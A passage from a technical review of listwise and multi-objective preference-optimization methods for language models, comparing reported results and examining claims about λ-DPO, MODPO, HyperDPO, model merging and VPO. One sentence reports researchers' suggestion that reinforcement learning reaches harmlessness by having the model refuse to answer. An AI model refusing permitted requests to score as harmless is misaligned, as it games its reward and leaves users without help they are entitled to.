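| Xie and colleagues: UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B | 19.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% | not tested | 21.6% (MPPO) |

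All the figures are win rates judged by a language model, but they are comparable only within a row because the opponents differ. The first four rows use lists of eight answers that a reward model scored. The UltraFeedback rows use the dataset's own four answers. Gupta and colleagues' figures are length-controlled results on AlpacaEval 2, and Xie and colleagues' come from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions.

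All-pairs DPO and Plackett–Luce train on the same answers in the same order, and neither uses the sizes of the scores, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loss. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the two were level on summaries, and all-pairs DPO was 1.5 points ahead on dialogue. Zhou and colleagues found Plackett–Luce slightly ahead with one model and slightly behind with the other, with both differences well within the reported error. Modeling the whole ranking at once therefore seems to add little or nothing to training on every pair from it.

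Xie and colleagues' result is an apparent exception, but it is weak evidence about Plackett–Luce training with the usual score. Plackett–Luce scored 5.4% and all pairs 14.6%, but they had replaced the implicit score with the policy's average probability per token, which lies between 0 and 1. With scores in that range, the Plackett–Luce model can't give the best of four answers more than a 48% chance of being chosen first, so it can't represent a strong preference.

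Other results from Xie and colleagues also suggest that Arena-Hard scores varied for reasons unrelated to the loss. Two of their pairwise versions compare the best answer with the other three, one by adding up three separate losses and the other by putting the three differences into a single loss. When the answers have similar scores, the two versions push the policy in almost the same direction, and the paper reports similar training curves. Yet one scored 5.1% on Arena-Hard and the other 21.6%. The gap was much smaller on MT-Bench, at 5.84 against 6.16 out of 10, and Plackett–Luce scored 5.87, close to DPO's 5.93.

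Pointwise training, which fits each answer's score without comparing it with the others, did poorly in both studies that tried it. Xie and colleagues' pointwise models scored 4.38 and 4.43 on MT-Bench, lower than their starting model, which scored 4.62. When every answer has a positive target, training can raise the probability of all of them, even the bad ones.

**Graded scores.** The best test of the scores alone comes from Liu and colleagues, who kept the lists and the basic pairwise loss fixed and changed only the weight $\Delta_{ij}$. The full weight did better than either a weight that ignored the sizes of the scores or one that ignored positions. The gain over unweighted pairs was 1.2 points on summaries, about the margin of error, and 3.1 points on dialogue. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the gains were 1.4 and 1.0 points. Human raters saw a clearer difference on summaries,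 where they chose LiPO-λ's answer as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for all-pairs DPO and 16% for Plackett–Luce. On dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%.

Cross-entropy also uses the scores, but it did worse than all-pairs DPO in every row of the table that includes it. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues set each answer's target by dividing its average win rate by the total for the list, instead of using an exponential with a temperature. With eight answers, even one that always wins gets a target of about 23%, so training stops strengthening the policy's preference for it while that preference is still mild.

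Chen and colleagues themselves used a sharper target, and their results with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback were better. InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for DPO on one pair per prompt and 7.38 for DPO on all six. In direct comparisons with the one-pair model, InfoNCA won 56.9% of the time and the six-pair model won 48.1%. But DPO on three pairs per prompt won 58.1%, without using the sizes of the scores. In Gupta and colleagues' replication, InfoNCA scored lower than one-pair DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

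InfoNCA shares a known weakness with DPO. Both depend only on the differences between answers' implicit scores, so the probability of the best answer can fall during training as long as the others fall faster. Chen and colleagues' second method, NCA, compares each answer's implicit score with zero, which in practice stopped the best answer's probability from falling. NCA won 59.4% of comparisons with one-pair DPO but scored slightly below InfoNCA on MT-Bench.

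DRPO has the largest lead in the table, but much of it comes from its new score function. With the ordinary implicit score, DRPO's win rate on the smaller Qwen model fell from 42.8% to 38.3%, which is within the reported error of LiPO's 35.6%. When Zhou and colleagues used the new score function with PiRank, an older ranking loss, PiRank's win rate rose from 26.1% to 42.4%, almost level with DRPO. They also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where DRPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.5% and LiPO 25.3%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. They did not report all-pairs DPO there, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the scores and how much from the additional answers.

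Zhou and colleagues raised their win rates by 5.6 and 8.6 points by training on every pair from a list of eight answers instead of a single pair. They still used the DPO loss and ignored the sizes of the scores, so the gain came from the additional answers. Liu and colleagues found that most losses performed better with lists of more than two answers, though only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. Gupta and colleagues saw steady gains with MPO as they went from two answers per prompt to eight.

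The pattern reverses on UltraFeedback's fixed sets of four answers, where all-pairs DPO did worse than one-pair DPO for both of Gupta and colleagues' models. Xie and colleagues found the same with their own score. This is possibly because the best and worst answers are far apart, while the additional pairs are mostly closer and GPT-4 orders them less reliably. Choosing from more answers can also help without any listwise loss. In the ActiveUltraFeedback experiment described earlier, using the best and worst of 30 answers for ordinary DPO roughly tripled the benefit of training.

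Additional answers take more computing time, so Gupta and colleagues also compared MPO with DPO on equal terms. On AlpacaEval 2, MPO trained on a quarter of the prompts outperformed DPO trained on half of them, and it was ahead at every checkpoint when both had the same training time. These tests support using several answers per prompt instead of collecting more prompts, although the two methods also used different losses.

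MPO's largest reported gain over DPO is less informative. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on its own answers, reached 49.0% with MPO and 40.3% with DPO. But the DPO figure comes from another team's paper, so differences in how the two teams generated and scored the answers could explain the gap.

### When the ranking is wrong

A longer list has more places for a scorer to make mistakes. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, add some protection to the Plackett–Luce loss. They mix the loss for the recorded ranking, $\tau$, with the loss for the ranking that fits the policy worst:

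$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=(1-\delta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\tau)+\delta\,\max_{\tau'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\tau').$$

A list of four answers has 24 possible rankings. Wu and colleagues prove that the worst one always lists the answers from the policy's least favored to its most favored, so there is no need to try them all. The added term penalizes the policy for being very sure of any order, so one bad label has less effect.

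They trained two Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback after deliberately corrupting the rankings. One kind of corruption swapped the two neighboring answers with the closest scores, and the other moved a lower-ranked answer to the top. The table shows how well each model then ranked held-out answers, measured by Kendall's correlation with the original rankings. The corrupted rows are for the case where every training list was affected, and $\delta$ is 0.05:

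| Training rankings | Model | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| Original | Qwen3-8B | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest pair swapped | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| Closest pair swapped | Qwen3-8B | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong answer at the top | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Wrong answer at the top | Qwen3-8B | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

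With the original rankings, pairs did slightly better for the small model and lists did better for the large one. Even the larger gap is modest. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.362 means about 68% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.316 means about 66%. Lists had a much bigger advantage when the top answer was wrong, probably because the rest of the ranking still held some correct information, while the only answer DPO treated as a winner was wrong. The robust version is sensitive to the setting of $\delta$. With $\delta=0.10$ and a wrong top answer, it did worse than plain Plackett–Luce for both models.

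Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the policy wrote new answers during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Without the protection, going from two answers per prompt to four lowered the win rate from 7.8% to 5.9% for the small model and from 25.0% to 23.8% for the large one. With the best setting for each, lists of four reached 10.5% and 28.9%, but pairs also improved, to 10.2% and 27.7%, so most of the gain came from the protection.

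### One ranking for several dimensions

Nearly all these experiments merge the preference dimensions before training starts. Xie and colleagues used one GPT-4 score from 1 to 10 for each answer, and Liu and colleagues ranked answers with a single reward model. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses ListUltraFeedback, a dataset whose rankings come from ArmoRM's combined score. Such a list keeps the answers, and the distances between them, that a pair leaves out, but as with any merged label, the policy can't learn from it which dimension decided the order.

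Longer lists don't remove a scorer's bias toward style either. Gupta and colleagues prove that MPO's error on a trait such as answer length shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of accepted answers. The proof treats the accepted answers as random draws from the set of truly acceptable ones, so it covers only sampling error. If the scorer accepts answers because they are long, accepting more of them will teach the policy that preference for length more precisely.

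*MoPLEx* (2026) handles rankings that reflect different criteria by fitting several Plackett–Luce models at once and estimating which model produced each ranking, so a single set of scores doesn't have to fit every ranking. λ-DPO, the method behind the disputed comparison of content and style, builds a separate target distribution from UltraFeedback's ratings on each criterion, so it doesn't have to infer the criteria.

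## How can one training run combine several dimensions?

λ-DPO keeps UltraFeedback's dimensions separate until it builds its training target, where it mixes them. Developers can also combine dimensions in three other places. They can add up the rewards, tell the model in its input which trade-off to make, or train one model per dimension and average the models' parameters. The choice affects which answers the policy learns to favor, how many training runs are needed to offer several trade-offs, and whether users can change the trade-off afterward.

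Consider four answers to one prompt, each scored from 1 to 5 on two dimensions:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3 |

D is a poor choice whatever developers value, because B and C beat it on both dimensions. An answer is *Pareto-optimal* if no other answer does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. A, B and C are Pareto-optimal and together form the *Pareto front*. The same definition applies to trained models, using each model's average scores. Researchers often judge a method by the Pareto front of the models it can produce.

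### What a weighted sum can reach

Turning several scores into one is called *scalarization*, and the usual way is a weighted sum:

$$U(y)=\sum_k \lambda_k\, r_k(y),\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\lambda_k=1.$$

If helpfulness has weight $w$ and honesty $1-w$, then A scores $2+3w$, B scores $5-2w$ and C always scores 4. B scores highest when $w$ is below 0.5, C between 0.5 and 0.67, and A above that. Developers can therefore select any answer on this front by changing the weight.

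That stops being true if C's honesty score drops from 4 to 3. C is still Pareto-optimal, because A is less honest and B is less helpful, but no weight selects it. It comes closest at $w=0.6$, where it scores 3.6 and both A and B score 3.8. On a graph of the two scores, C now lies below the straight line between A and B, and a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) give a starker example in *Vector Policy Optimization*, where two answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a third scores (0.49, 0.49). No weights make the third answer the best, though many people might prefer it. Ren, Xiao and colleagues note in *HyperDPO* that a weighted sum can reach the whole front when the front is convex, meaning that it has no inward dents like the one at C.

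This matters for a language model only if developers care about the scores of individual answers, not just the averages. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 4 for helpfulness and 3.5 for honesty, which is better than the weakened C. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that some mixture of the answers a weighted sum can select will always match or beat any other answer on every dimension, on average. But each user gets only one answer, and half of them would get A, which scores 2 for honesty. Averages are the wrong measure if a very dishonest answer does more harm than a very honest one does good.

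### Adding up the rewards

The most direct method trains one reward model per dimension and runs reinforcement learning on their weighted sum. MODPO reaches the same ideal policy with a loss much like DPO's. Suppose developers have preference pairs for honesty and a reward model for helpfulness, $r_2$. The best policy for the weighted sum satisfies the DPO identity, with the sum in place of the single reward:

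$$\lambda_1 r_1(x,y)+\lambda_2 r_2(x,y)=\beta\log\rho(y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Solving for the honesty reward gives

$$r_1(x,y)=\frac{1}{\lambda_1}\big[\beta\log\rho(y)-\lambda_2 r_2(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)\big].$$

The honesty labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels again. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda_1}\big[\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)-\lambda_2\big(r_2(x,y_w)-r_2(x,y_l)\big)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

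The last term changes how strongly each pair affects the policy. Suppose the weights are equal and the short election reply wins on honesty. If the helpfulness model scores it 2 points below the long reply, the expression inside σ starts at 2. This implies an 88% probability that the short reply wins, so the pair changes the policy only slightly. If the short reply were 2 points more helpful instead, that probability would start at 12% and the pair would change the policy much more. The policy therefore learns most from pairs on which the two dimensions agree. If raters chose the short reply in less than 88% of comparisons, training would move the policy toward the long one, because its lead in helpfulness would outweigh its deficit in honesty.

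Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with reinforcement learning on two tasks. The first was to balance helpfulness and harmlessness in answers to provocative prompts, using 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset that labels the two separately. The second was to answer questions from a Wikipedia passage while improving relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. Training one model for the first task took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. For the second task, it took 9.4 and 34.0 GPU-hours, respectively.

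MODPO's front was at least as good as reinforcement learning's in a test where two fixed reward models supplied both the training labels and the final scores. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, and reinforcement learning slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning discovers harmlessness easily because a model can achieve it by refusing to answer. MODPO did better on the question-answering task, where the reward models used in training again did the scoring. No people judged the answers in either task.

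The main drawback of MODPO is that each model is trained for one fixed weighting of the dimensions, so a new weighting would require another run. The researchers trained six models to cover the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

A simpler alternative is to train on both sets of pairs at once and minimize a weighted sum of the two DPO losses. This did consistently worse than MODPO in the test with fixed reward models. When the labels for a pair conflict and the weights are equal, the gradients of the two losses cancel at the start of training, even if one reply is far more honest and only slightly less helpful. A weighted sum of rewards accounts for the size of each difference.

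### Mixing the targets

λ-DPO also takes a weighted sum of losses, but each loss covers a whole list of answers and uses their scores. For each dimension $k$, Sun and colleagues use the listwise cross-entropy from the last section, $\mathcal{L}^{(k)}=-\sum_i p_i^{(k)}\log q_i$. The target $p^{(k)}$ comes from the answers' scores on that dimension, with $\alpha=1$, and the policy's own distribution is

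$$q_i=\frac{\rho(y_i)^\beta}{\sum_j\rho(y_j)^\beta}.$$

λ-DPO weights these losses and adds them up. Since $\log q_i$ is the same for every dimension, the weights can move inside the sum over answers:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\lambda}=\sum_k\lambda_k\mathcal{L}^{(k)}=-\sum_i\Big(\sum_k\lambda_k p_i^{(k)}\Big)\log q_i=-\sum_i p_i^{\lambda}\log q_i.$$

Training with a weighted sum of losses is therefore the same as training on one mixed target, $p^\lambda$. The full objective averages this loss over prompts and over values of λ, which the method can draw at random.

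To find the direction of each training step, write $s_i=\beta\log\rho(y_i)$, so that $\log q_i=s_i-\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The targets add up to one, which simplifies the loss to $-\sum_i p_i^\lambda s_i+\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}^{\lambda}=-\beta\sum_i\big(p_i^{\lambda}-q_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Each step therefore moves the policy's shares toward the mixed target. The paper's gradient omits the factor β, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

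The mixing rule has a consequence that is easy to miss. λ-DPO converts the scores to distributions first and averages afterward. Developers could instead average the scores and then convert the result. With equal weights on helpfulness and honesty, the two methods give different targets for the four answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness target | Honesty target | λ-DPO: average of the two targets | Target from the average score |
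|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 2) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| B (3, 5) | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| C (4, 4) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| D (1, 3) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

λ-DPO favors the two specialists, A and B. The average score puts the compromise, C, level with B. Every answer starts with a share of 0.25, so λ-DPO's first step pushes C down slightly, while training on the average score would push it up.

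This is because averaging scores before taking exponentials is equivalent to multiplying the two targets, taking the square root and rescaling. A very low value on either dimension therefore lowers an answer's combined value, as honesty does for A. λ-DPO adds the targets instead, so a high value on one dimension can make up for a value near zero on the other. The result resembles a policy that favors helpfulness some of the time and honesty at other times.

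A small β makes the difference much larger, because the loss is lowest when $q$ equals the target and $q$ contains $\rho$ only to the power β. With β = 0.1, the ideal λ-DPO policy would raise B's probability, relative to the reference model, about 70 times as much as C's.

The experiments may not have come close to that ideal. In the code printed with the July 2025 version of the paper, Sun and colleagues divide each answer's log probability by its length, a step their equations leave out. With β = 0.1, matching the λ-DPO column above would then require B's advantage over D to average about 20 units of log probability per token, a factor of nearly 500 million. No realistic policy could reach that advantage, so $q$ would stay close to 0.25 for each answer and training would keep pushing in roughly the same direction.

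### Can users change λ after training?

Sun and colleagues claim in the July version that changing λ at inference, when people use the trained model, adapts it to different preferences without retraining. Their equations don't support this. The following argument is not theirs, but it relies only on the loss above.

The weights λ appear in the target $p^\lambda$ and nowhere else. The policy's distribution, $q$, depends on the prompt, the answers and the model's parameters θ. For fixed parameters, the loss is therefore a linear function of λ, and averaging it over random values gives

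$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[\mathcal{L}^{\lambda}(\theta)\big]=\sum_k\mathbb{E}[\lambda_k]\,\mathcal{L}^{(k)}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}^{\bar\lambda}(\theta),\qquad \bar\lambda=\mathbb{E}[\lambda].$$

The gradient averages in the same way. If λ is drawn uniformly from all possible weightings of four dimensions, its mean is 0.25 for each. Random sampling therefore has the same expected loss and the same best policy as training with equal weights throughout, and only adds noise to the individual steps. The paper's learned scheduler draws λ from a different distribution, so it amounts to training at that distribution's mean.

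The trained policy takes a prompt as input but not λ, so a user cannot change λ to get more honesty and less helpfulness. Getting a different trade-off from λ-DPO requires training another model with a different average λ.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues proved the matching result for reinforcement learning when the policy gives one answer at a time. They also tested it with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. One version kept the weights equal, and the other drew random weights without giving them to the model. They then took the best of 30 answers to each prompt. On a maze task, both versions had an average score of 0.432. On a chain-of-reasoning task, the averages were 0.236 and 0.237. On a tool-use task, random weights did slightly worse, at 0.907 against 0.925.

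### How well does λ-DPO perform?

In the later version of their paper, Sun and colleagues report that Llama 3.2-1B averaged 46.23% on six benchmarks after λ-DPO. It averaged 43.69% after DPO and 43.65% after SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The July version had shown a smaller gain for Llama and included a second model, Qwen 1.8B:

| Benchmark | Llama, DPO | Llama, λ-DPO | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, λ-DPO |
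|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 45.8% | 46.0% | 37.9% | 41.8% |
| ARC (school science) | 36.4% | 37.5% | 27.1% | 28.4% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 45.6% | 45.9% | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 37.8% | 41.4% | 36.6% | 31.2% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 69.6% | 71.4% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 31.2% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| Average | 44.4% | 46.1% | 35.0% | 37.7% |

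The averages in the two versions aren't directly comparable, because the later version replaces GSM8K with MathQA, another math test. The table gives no margins of error, and some gains are small. Llama's improvement on Winograd, for example, is five questions out of 273.

Most of Qwen's gain comes from GSM8K, where the DPO model scored only 0.8%. It may have stopped giving answers in the expected form, rather than being unable to do the arithmetic. On the other five tests, λ-DPO's average lead is only 0.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, the test closest to honesty, rose by 3.6 points for Llama and fell by 5.4 for Qwen.

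These tests are also a poor measure of the dimensions λ-DPO trains on. On a multiple-choice question, the software checks which option the model gives the highest probability. The model doesn't write an answer, so the test can't show whether its answers have become more helpful, better at following instructions or more open about doubt. Of the tests in the table, only GSM8K requires a written solution. Preference training mainly changes how a model responds, whereas its knowledge of school science comes mostly from pretraining. A more suitable test would be to train models with several values of λ, have them write answers, and check whether the score on each dimension rises with its weight.

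The comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of mixing dimensions either. λ-DPO learned from graded lists of four answers and DPO learned from pairs, so the lists alone could explain some of the gain. The next section covers a better comparison, in which λ-DPO is also trained on one dimension at a time, so every model learns from lists.

### Telling the model which trade-off to make

Developers can give users control after training by making the trade-off part of the model's input. SteerLM, a 2023 Nvidia method, does this with target scores. A model first predicts attribute scores for a large set of answers. The policy then learns to produce each answer from the prompt and the answer's scores, such as 4 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity. After training, a user who wants a short, helpful answer enters those scores. Wang and colleagues created HelpSteer as training data for this method,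 which explains why it includes dimensions like verbosity, where neither high nor low scores are inherently better.

SteerLM learns from examples instead of comparisons, and a user can request a combination of scores that rarely or never occurred in the data. HyperDPO (Ren et al.) takes weights as input instead of scores. Its loss is almost the same as λ-DPO's, a weighted sum of listwise cross-entropies with randomly drawn weights. But λ-DPO's policy doesn't receive the weights, whereas in HyperDPO each draw of λ trains the model's behavior for that λ, so the averaging argument above no longer applies.

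Language models normally take text as input, so HyperDPO needs a way to give the model a list of numerical weights. It adds a learned prefix to the input and uses the weights to mask parts of that prefix, which leaves the rest of the model's architecture unchanged. Its loss can also include a penalty that pushes the losses on the different dimensions toward the proportions given by the weights. This can help it reach dented parts of a front, which a plain weighted sum misses.

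Ren and colleagues also prove that users can adjust how far the model departs from its starting point. If $s_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's score for an answer and $s_\beta$ the trained model's score, then for any positive $c$, up to a constant,

$$s_{c\beta}=\Big(1-\frac1c\Big)s_{\text{base}}+\frac1c\,s_{\beta}.$$

Setting $c=2$ gives the ideal model for twice the β, halfway between the two scores, with no further training.

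A model may ignore the weights even when they are in its input. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained a policy on their maze task with the weights written in the prompt. A route through these mazes can collect gold or diamonds but doesn't have enough steps to collect both, so different weights should lead to different routes. The policy settled on one kind of behavior and ignored the weights. Its best-of-three score was 0.205 whether the prompt contained the target weights or random ones, compared with 0.432 for ordinary GRPO. This is one training run on an artificial task, but it shows that developers should check whether changing the weights changes the answers.

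Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, put the dimensions in the prompt too, but without user-chosen weights. They trained on HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness scores and had GPT-4o add scores for instruction-following. Each dimension $k$ has its own version of the prompt, $x_k$, which tells the model to focus on that dimension and includes the scoring criteria. The loss for a pair is

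$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AMoPO}}=-\sum_k\alpha_k\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_k)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_k)\Big),$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. It needs no reward model or reference model, so it takes less memory than MODPO.

AMoPO sets the weights $\alpha_k$ automatically. For each version of the prompt, it calculates the mean and variance of the probabilities the model gives to the answers' tokens, then draws a random number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. It converts these numbers into weights that add up to one. The weights therefore reflect how predictable the answers are under each prompt, which may have little to do with how much users value each dimension.

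The weights are also likely to stay close to equal on average. If the mean probabilities were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the random draws matched them exactly, the weights would be 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The same answer is the winner in all three terms, so a reply that is more helpful but less correct would count as better even under the correctness prompt. Liu and colleagues report that AMoPO outperformed competing methods by 28.5%, but this design gives the policy little information about conflicts between dimensions.

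### Averaging separately trained models

The last place to combine dimensions is in the finished models. Developers train one model per dimension from the same starting point, then average their parameters:

$$\theta_\lambda=\sum_k\lambda_k\theta_k.$$

*Model merging* combines models that were each trained on one dimension, and the merged models are sometimes called "soups". Once the single-dimension models exist, any new weighting of the dimensions needs only arithmetic. With four dimensions and weights in steps of 0.25, there are 35 possible weightings. Covering them all would take 35 training runs with MODPO or λ-DPO, four with merging and one with HyperDPO.

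Merging is an approximation, because a language model's outputs do not change in proportion to its parameters. Averaging the parameters of a helpful model and an honest one may not produce the same model as training with equal weights. Zhou and colleagues merged two DPO models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and MODPO's front was consistently better than the merged models' front in the test with fixed reward models. Similarly, Tsoi and Dönmez's blended models did not reliably match a model trained at the chosen weights.

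Merging can still be a sensible first step, because developers can use it to try many weightings with little compute and then train a model directly for the one they prefer.

### Priorities, sentences and agreement

All the methods so far let a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. Sometimes developers don't want that. For example, no amount of helpful detail in an answer about a drug dose should make up for a dangerous error.

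A *priority ordering* ranks the dimensions instead of weighting them. In a strict ordering with honesty first, the more honest answer always ranks higher and helpfulness only breaks ties, so B would rank first of the four answers. But small differences in honesty then decide the ranking, and a one-point gap in GPT-4's honesty scores may be noise. A threshold is less sensitive to such differences. If developers require an honesty score of at least 3 and then choose the most helpful answer, they choose C. They would still choose C if its honesty score were only 3, the case in which no weighted sum could select it.

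Self-Priority Alignment (SPA) puts trustworthiness ahead of helpfulness. A model writes and scores its own answers, and SPA builds preference pairs in which helpfulness counts only after the answers meet a standard for honesty or harmlessness. SPA needs no human labels, but a model that can't recognize its own errors will accept some wrong answers as meeting the standard.

2D-DPO, from 2024, scores each sentence of an answer on several aspects, because one score for the whole answer doesn't show where its faults are. In the long election reply, the general explanation of the Electoral College could score well for correctness while the sentence with the wrong number of electors scores badly. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the loss can weight each sentence separately. Training can then discourage the false figures without discouraging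 the explanation. This requires many more judgements per answer, and some faults, such as a missing caveat, don't belong to any one sentence.

Developers can also avoid trade-offs by training only on answers where the dimensions agree. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B write four answers to each of 13,559 prompts from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Three copies of a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factual accuracy and conciseness, and a fourth subtracted up to 0.15 for flaws in reasoning. An answer counted as good only if all three scores were at least 7, and as bad only if all were 4 or below. The scores also had to be close together.

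Only 1,871 of the 54,236 answers passed, or 3.45%. Yao and colleagues trained on these with KTO, a method that learns from single answers labeled good or bad. They compared the result with other training sets on MT-Bench:

| Training data for Mistral-7B | Examples | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 7.41 |
| UltraFeedback pairs, with DPO | 10,000 | 7.08 |
| Random sample of the model's own answers | 1,871 | 7.10 |
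| Answers selected for helpfulness only | 1,871 | 7.18 |
| Answers on which all three judges agreed, before the flaw check | 2,043 | 7.24 |
| The same, after the flaw check | 1,871 | 7.50 |

Selecting for agreement across three dimensions did slightly better than selecting on helpfulness alone, but only the full method beat the starting model. Its final step removed 172 answers and accounts for more than half of the gain over the helpfulness-only set. In separate comparisons on 129 new prompts, GPT-4o preferred the full method's model to one trained with SimPO 50.4% of the time and preferred the SimPO model 27.1% of the time.

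Without the requirement that scores be close together, 4,297 answers passed, so that rule seems to have removed more than half. This is hard to explain, because three scores that all lie between 7 and 10, or between 1 and 4, are already close. Their variance can exceed the paper's limit of 2.5 only if they fall almost exactly at the two ends of the range, such as 7, 10 and 10, and under one common definition of variance it can't exceed the limit at all.

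The method worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B, whose MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.80. Mistral's math score also fell, from 6.45 to 5.70, perhaps because the conciseness judge marked down long derivations. Selecting for agreement also doesn't teach a model how to handle conflicts. The short election reply is honest and concise but not helpful, so the filter would probably discard it, along with most other answers that involve a hard choice.

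### Reinforcement learning with several rewards at once

The methods above aim for a single answer that reflects the chosen trade-off. Vector Policy Optimization, or VPO, trains a model to write several answers that make different trade-offs, so that a later step can choose among them. The model writes $m$ answers in one output and can see the earlier ones as it writes the next. The set $S$ of answers gets one reward:

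$$R(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\Big[\max_{y\in S}\sum_k\lambda_k r_k(x,y)\Big].$$

For each random draw of the weights, only the best answer in the set counts. In the example with helpfulness and honesty, three copies of C get a reward of 4. The set of A, B and C gets about 4.42, because A scores best under weightings that favor helpfulness and B under those that favor honesty. The maximum has to be inside the average, because with only one answer in the set, the reward is linear in λ and training with random weights is again equivalent to training at their mean.

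Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to write three answers at a time and compared them with models trained by GRPO on a fixed weighted sum. They scored every answer with GRPO's own weights, which should favor GRPO:

| Task | GRPO, best of 3 | VPO, best of 3 | GRPO, best of 30 | VPO, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.432 | 0.512 | 0.432 | 0.593 |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 0.711 | 0.742 | 0.728 | 0.832 |
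| EUREQA (chains of clues) | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.236 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL (calling software tools) | 0.921 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.952 |

GRPO gained little from extra attempts because its answers had become nearly identical. VPO's answers stayed varied, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. In a separate set of runs on MuSiQue, VPO scored 0.779 for the best of three attempts, while GRPO with three times as many training attempts scored 0.763, so extra feedback during training doesn't explain VPO's lead there.

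Training for the best of several answers provides some of the benefit even without a vector of rewards. One such method, which uses a single fixed reward, scored 0.802 on MuSiQue and 0.954 on ToolRL for the best of 30 answers, compared with VPO's 0.832 and 0.952. VPO is a poor choice when users see only one answer. On a programming benchmark, GRPO solved more problems on the first attempt, and VPO overtook it only with more attempts.

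VPO showed no such advantage on UltraFeedback prompts, where the rewards were ArmoRM's five UltraFeedback outputs. For a single answer, VPO's average overall score was 0.700, the same as the untrained model's, while GRPO's was 0.741. For the best of about 50 answers, VPO scored 0.776 and GRPO scored 0.779.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the five rewards. The average correlation between them was 0.95 in VPO's answers and 0.82 in GRPO's, compared with 0.39 or less on the maze, MuSiQue and EUREQA. When every reward favors the same answer, there are no trade-offs for a set of different answers to cover. ToolRL doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because its rewards had a correlation of 0.86 in VPO's answers and VPO still did better on the best of 30. The UltraFeedback result also depends on ArmoRM, whose outputs seem to be less distinct than the ratings it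 learned from. A scorer that separated honesty from helpfulness more sharply might give VPO more trade-offs to cover.

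## What changes when a model is trained on one dimension alone?

Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-1B with λ-DPO four times, each time giving one set of UltraFeedback scores all the weight. They compared the results with a model that weighted all four sets equally. The average accuracy on six benchmarks hardly varied:

| Scores used in training | July 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
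| Helpfulness | 45.93% | 45.63% |
| Honesty | 45.98% | 45.61% |
| Instruction-following | 45.43% | 45.78% |
| Fourth dimension | 45.48% | 45.53% |
| All four equally | 46.12% | 46.23% |

The two versions used different math tests, but the order within each column is still informative. Instruction-following ranked last in the July version and first in the later one, a reversal that could easily happen if the order were due to chance.

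Sun and colleagues concluded that "content-driven" and "stylistic" dimensions give comparable results. In the July version of their paper, the two content models averaged 0.5 points more than the two stylistic ones, and in the later version the stylistic models were ahead by less than 0.1 points. Averages this close could also mean that the four models learned much the same thing, that the benchmarks couldn't detect what they had learned, or that none of the scores measured style.

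### What was the fourth dimension?

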